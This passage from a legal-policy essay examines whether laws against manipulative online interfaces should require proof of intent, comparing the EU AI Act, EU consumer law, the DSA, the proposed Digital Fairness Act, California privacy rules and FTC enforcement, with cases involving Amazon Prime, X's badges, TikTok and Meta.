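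| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, unless they are subliminal | Needed only for subliminal techniques | Not needed | Appreciable impairment, a changed decision and significant harm |
| California's privacy law and regulations | A factor, but not decisive | Not needed | Not needed | Substantial effect on autonomy, decision-making or choice |
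| US federal rule on deception | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice |
| US federal rule on unfairness | Not needed | Not needed, but consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury | Not needed | Substantial injury that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise materially distort economic behaviour |

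### EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers almost everything traders do to sell to consumers. It bans misleading practices, aggressive ones such as harassment, and any other practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' decisions. Under Article 11, a court or authority can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss.

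The EU's Court of Justice took this literally in a 2015 case about UPC, a cable company in Hungary. UPC gave a customer the wrong date for the end of his billing period. He timed his cancellation by that date and so paid two providers at once. The Court held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading practice, even if UPC had not meant to mislead him. By this standard, the invented recipe app would be in breach from the day its payment page pushed the yearly charge off the screen.

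Some provisions of the directive explicitly refer to the trader's state of mind. Its blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes advertising a product and then refusing to show it "with the intention of promoting a different product". A court assessing whether a practice is aggressive must consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware". Because the directive mentions state of mind explicitly in these provisions, it is hard to argue that the rest implicitly requires intent.

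The directive deals mostly with hidden information, but one provision concerns a hidden motive. Under it, a trader can mislead consumers by failing to make the commercial purpose of a practice clear. This would cover a business that tries to sell something by sending an advertisement made to look like a utility bill. Such disguise is only one of many ways to treat consumers unfairly under the directive.

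### "Purposefully manipulative" techniques in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, and a breach can cost a firm up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has four parts, and all of them must be present:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
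3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

"Purposefully" in the first part seems to require intent, while "or the effect" in the second seems to make it unnecessary. The two are compatible if "purposefully" applies to the technique and "or the effect" applies to the harm. For instance, a provider might design a companion chatbot to make users feel guilty about ending a conversation, only because longer conversations sell more subscriptions. If a lonely user then gives up treatment for depression to stay online, the technique was purposeful but the harm was not. This reading fits Recital 29, under which the provider need not have intended significant harm.

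The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further, describing purposefully manipulative techniques as ones designed or "objectively aimed" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. This is close to Klenk's later view that a purpose can be a function nobody intended. This reading prevents firms from escaping the ban by leaving the design to a machine, but it also means that "purposefully" excludes little beyond accidents. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge could give the word its ordinary meaning.

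Recital 29 covers techniques that people do not consciously notice and techniques that they notice but cannot control or resist, so awareness is not a defence. The drafters thus assumed, contrary to Susser and colleagues, that knowing about an influence is not always enough to resist it. The experiments on aggressive dark patterns and repeated requests give that assumption some support.

Most dark patterns fall outside Article 5 because it requires significant harm. A buyer who pays €60 instead of €5 has a good complaint, but the loss would be hard to call significant harm, even though the guidelines allow a regulator to consider how harm accumulates and how many people it affects. The software that tests the recipe app's pages may not even legally be an AI system. The recital also states that lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

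### California and the US federal rules

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, agreement obtained through a dark pattern is not consent. The Act defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect" of subverting or impairing users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. Despite the word "designed", the state's regulations treat a business's intent as "not determinative" but "a factor to be considered". An interface may still be a dark pattern if the business did not intend the effect but knows about it and does nothing, and deliberate ignorance can also count against the business.

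These provisions suit the recipe app well. The firm would gain nothing by refusing to open its page on a phone, and having read the complaints would weaken its position. But intent is an odd factor in deciding whether an interface *has an effect*, except as evidence when nobody has measured the effect.

California's privacy agency has acted against designs without having to show that a company planned to mislead people. In March 2025 it fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 for several breaches, including a cookie tool that let visitors accept all cookies in one step but required two steps to refuse them. In May 2025 it fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because its cookie banner was faulty for 40 days and kept people from opting out. An outside supplier ran the privacy tool, but the agency said the retailer would have noticed the fault if it had monitored its website. Revised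 regulations that took effect in January 2026 add that closing a consent pop-up does not count as agreeing, which many users already believe.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Since 1983 it has treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something "material", meaning something likely to affect what they choose. In Article 25 of the DSA, the term instead describes how badly an interface impairs a decision.

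A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. It can meet this test without creating a false belief. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Hiddenness matters here because people can rarely avoid what they do not notice, but they can also be unable to reasonably avoid an obstacle they see.

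The federal statute on subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires online sellers to disclose the terms of an automatically renewing subscription before asking for payment details, to obtain the buyer's express informed consent, and to provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC added more detailed rules in 2024, known as "click to cancel", but a federal appeals court struck them down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in making them.

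### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The largest change in the EU in 2026 is still a proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the European Commission published on 11 November. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it.

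Article 10 would ban traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the ban borrows the wording of Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover the recipe app and the airline with the pre-ticked insurance box, but not the invented furniture marketplace, because its customers are companies.

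The drafters have kept the troublesome word "otherwise" in the ban, which extends to interfaces likely to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", so lawyers could have the same argument about whether all manipulation is material. The words "likely to" do remove one doubt, because a regulator would not have to wait until a page had misled people. "Economic behaviour" sounds narrower than the DSA's free and informed decisions, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A feed that keeps people scrolling could therefore fall under the ban even if nobody buys anything.

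An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a count of ten, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. The list covers open pressure as well as hidden tricks. Nobody would have to prove intent or effect, only that the design was on the page, as with the existing right to a refund for pre-ticked extras.

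A firm's knowledge does matter in the proposal's rules on personalisation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the proposal would bar traders from using profiling to target advertisements at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. A similar test would apply to personalised prices likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out. This is reasonable, because otherwise every online shop might start checking its customers' ages, but it also protects traders who avoid finding out.

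In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising does not include it. This would matter for the invented banking app that offers loans when a user is upset. Unless the user is a minor, the article would apply only if the app used specially protected data, such as health data, and it is unclear whether a bad mood inferred from someone's typing would count. If the article did not apply, a regulator would have to argue under Article 10 that the app manipulates users, or rely on the rules about aggressive practices.

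For addictive design, the proposal covers foreseeable effects as well as intended ones. Stanciuc reports that services would have to let users switch off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. A firm could not defend itself by showing that it had only wanted to make its feed entertaining. But the remedy depends on users finding the switch and using it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights but objects that it leaves too much to users. Defaults strongly affect what people do, so keeping these features off until a user asks for them would probably achieve more.

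Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. If lost time counts as detriment, a cancellation procedure can measurably harm even subscribers who manage to cancel.

### Amazon Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. Amazon staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and a choice among fifteen options in the process.

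None of the charges required the FTC to prove that Amazon meant to trick anyone. In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the subscription statute by collecting customers' payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. The order of information on the page was enough for that finding. The FTC also did not have to show that anything was hidden in the philosophers' sense, since subscribers going through the cancellation pages could see that Amazon was trying to keep them.

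Even so, the FTC emphasised what Amazon knew. It alleged that executives had slowed or rejected clearer designs because these hurt revenue. In internal messages, staff described "subscription driving" as "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". Such messages show that staff recognised the problem, though not how many people enrolled by mistake. That knowledge is relevant to whether Amazon had to pay civil penalties and whether its executives were personally liable.

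Amazon settled for $2.5 billion a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The settlement also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, in place of wording such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and to make cancelling as easy as joining.

The refunds show how a regulator can estimate an effect without asking millions of people what they once believed. Customers received money automatically if they had enrolled through one of the disputed pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Someone who pays for a subscription but hardly uses it may well not have wanted it. The method is crude because some people willingly pay for things they never use, and others who enrolled by mistake will have used the benefits anyway.

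### X's blue badges

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. About €45 million was for the blue "verified" badges, and the rest was for failings in X's advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. Anyone could buy a badge without X meaningfully checking who they were. The Commission found that this deceives users about which accounts are authentic. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

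X sold the badges openly and any user could look up what they cost, so a strict hiddenness condition might have given X a defence. But users see the badge next to a post, without the subscription terms, and the word "verified" gives them false information at that moment. The Commission did not need to find that X intended to deceive anyone, although X's awareness and financial incentives formed part of its reasoning.

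### Proceedings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has also announced several preliminary findings against TikTok and against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. These are formal accusations, which a company can answer before the Commission decides.

One case concerns dark patterns in the narrow sense. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission accuses Meta of failing to give users a simple way to report illegal content. According to a news report reproduced in BHRRC's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, Meta had added unnecessary steps, and the design could be "confusing and dissuading". Both words describe the design's effect on users. A user who gives up partway through a report has met an obstacle, whether Meta put it there to save money on moderators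 or because nobody had reviewed the form. Meta denies the breach.

The other findings mostly rest on a duty, which applies only to very large platforms, to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures to reduce them. In February 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) applied this duty to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. In July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) made a similar accusation.

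*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that TikTok's endless supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok calls the findings "categorically false". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the DSA makes platforms responsible for "the effects they can have on their users". Nothing about infinite scroll is secret, and most people who have spent longer on it than they intended could explain how it works.

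In July the Commission also accused TikTok of letting children make their accounts public, which may expose them to bullying or abuse, according to CNA's *TikTok charged with breaching EU tech rules on online safety for kids* (2026). In November it objected to the recommendation system. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok shows. Probably no one at TikTok set out to show sad videos to sad people. A system that selects whatever people keep watching can produce this effect without anyone intending it, just as the recipe app's software produced its payment page.

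The duty to assess risks resembles a rule against negligence. The Commission does not have to show that Meta wanted people to use Instagram compulsively, and it can object before anyone has measured exactly how much harm the design does. Eastleigh Voice's *EU says Meta breached digital rules over addictive Facebook, Instagram design* reports that the central argument is that Meta understood the risks or should have. The duty removes the incentive to avoid looking for risks, because failing to look is itself the breach. It would be a heavy burden for a small service such as a recipe app, which is presumably why it applies only to the largest platforms.

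Past warnings can serve as evidence under this duty. The most recent finding, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), concerns scam advertisements. Meta's first four annual reports all identified this risk, yet it stayed largely unchanged, and the Commission infers that Meta failed to learn from experience. The same reasoning would apply to interface design.

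### Proof, penalties and personal liability

Even where a rule concerns only effects, evidence of intent can help a regulator prove the effect. American courts have accepted this in lawsuits between competitors. In *U-Haul v. Jartran* (1986), a federal appeals court held that when a firm spends heavily on trying to deceive consumers, a court may presume that the firm succeeded. If this presumption applied to interfaces, a regulator could rely on an incriminating memo unless the firm could show that its design had misled nobody.

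Intent also affects penalties. The Commission can fine a very large platform under the DSA only if the breach was intentional or negligent, although it can find a breach without either. The fine can reach 6% of worldwide turnover and depends on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. In the United States, a firm that breaks the subscription statute is liable for civil penalties only if it knew its conduct was unlawful, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. California's privacy law originally set a maximum of $2,500 for each violation and $7,500 for each intentional one, and both figures have since risen with inflation.

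Negligence by a company is easier to prove than it may sound. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a landlord's handling of its tenants' data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a fine under the GDPR requires intention or negligence. It added that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if its managers did not know about the conduct. If courts apply the same approach to the DSA, a large platform could not escape a fine by arguing that only its support staff knew about the complaints and only its sales team knew about the revenue.

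Since a 2019 reform, EU consumer law has also listed the trader's financial benefit among the factors that determine a fine. But a misleading page can still be profitable when fines are capped at a percentage of turnover. For coordinated cross-border cases, national maximums must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The recipe app takes in about €2.6 million a year after refunds, so a 4% fine would be about €104,000. The misleading page earns it an extra €36,000 a month, enough to cover the fine in three months.

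Refunds would work better, and they require no finding of fault. On the earlier figures, about 950 buyers a month think they are paying for a single month, and about 200 of them already get their money back. Refunding the other 750 would cost the firm €45,000 a month. The new page would then earn €9,000 a month less than the old one did, so the firm would have a reason to change it, whatever anyone had intended.

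Personal liability depends more on what somebody knew. In FTC cases, a court can order individuals to stop a practice if they took part in it or had authority to control it. To make them pay, the agency usually has to show that they knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it, or suspected it and avoided finding out. In the Amazon case, the judge ruled before trial that two senior executives would be personally liable for the company's violations of the subscription statute. A demanding test seems right for personal liability, because a company can absorb a fine for an honest mistake, but an engineer who combined two harmless-looking changes should not lose his savings over it.

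### Should a ban require intent?

Firms can reasonably complain that the law doesn't give them fair notice. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), one EU law can treat a step that a subscription company takes to retain customers as manipulative while another permits it. Jakubek argues that because designers cannot avoid steering users altogether, they need to know where the boundary lies, and that uncertainty about it hurts both firms and consumers.

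Requiring intent is a traditional remedy for vague laws, since people who mean to do what a law forbids can hardly claim they had no warning. In a 1982 case about a local rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, the US Supreme Court remarked that requiring a guilty state of mind can make up for some vagueness, particularly about whether people have adequate notice of what is forbidden.

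A law can guide designers only if they can tell what it forbids. A ban on "intentionally manipulating" users is no clearer than a ban on manipulating them, because a designer who is unsure whether a button worded to make users feel guilty is manipulative will be just as unsure whether creating it on purpose counts as intentional manipulation. A ban on intending to confuse people would be clearer, but it wouldn't cover nagging and obstruction. Specific rules, such as a list of forbidden designs, give better notice than either ban. Amazon argued that the requirement to provide a "simple" way to cancel was too vague, but the judge rejected that argument in 2024.

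Firms also worry that rules against manipulation would cover ordinary marketing, since a good photograph changes what people buy. Existing laws address this without an intent test. A breach of EU consumer law requires, at least under the general clause, that the trader fell short of professional diligence, and under US law the test is whether reasonable consumers would be misled. An intent condition would be a poor way to separate ordinary marketing from manipulation anyway. Almost every advertiser intends to influence people, so requiring that intention would exempt almost none of them, while the recipe app would be exempt if the law required an intention to mislead.

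The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and limits on that freedom must be proportionate. Ordering a firm to move a line of text above a button is a small restriction, whatever the firm intended, but requiring a firm with five employees to survey customers after every change would be a large one. The Digital Fairness Act would apply twelve months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for redesigning interfaces across all online trade with consumers. These are good reasons to give firms longer deadlines and small firms lighter duties, but not to leave a misleading page up because nobody meant it to mislead.

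Intent is difficult to prove, however. The FTC needed more than two years and access to Amazon's internal messages to bring its case to trial, and during that time the judge found that Amazon had wrongly withheld thousands of documents as legally privileged. Few consumer authorities would have the resources to do the same for an ordinary online shop. Other firms have presumably also become more careful about what their staff write down because of the publicity about the "shady world" message. If liability depended on such messages, the firms with the most cautious lawyers would be the least likely to be held liable.

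Evasion may be the more serious problem, because it does not require dishonesty. A firm can buy its cookie banner from a supplier, let software choose its pages and reward managers for sales alone. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs predictably result from the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If so, often no individual will have planned them. This predictability also weakens the firms' complaint about notice, since a company that pays its staff for every cancellation they prevent can guess that its cancellation page will make cancelling difficult.

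According to Sibony and colleagues' summary, the Digital Fairness Act also bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its new rules on digital fairness. This should stop a trader from, for example, providing the required cancellation button but making it hard to find. Like the other prohibitions, this ban would be much less useful if a regulator first had to show why the trader put the button there.

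The firms' arguments therefore give little support to requiring intent before a regulator can order a change. Their remaining objection is that designers may give up harmless experiments for fear of what the results will show. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by not fining a firm that checked what its customers understood and promptly corrected the page if it found a problem. The regulator would have to judge whether the check was genuine, because a firm that wants to keep a confusing page can easily write a survey that finds no confusion.
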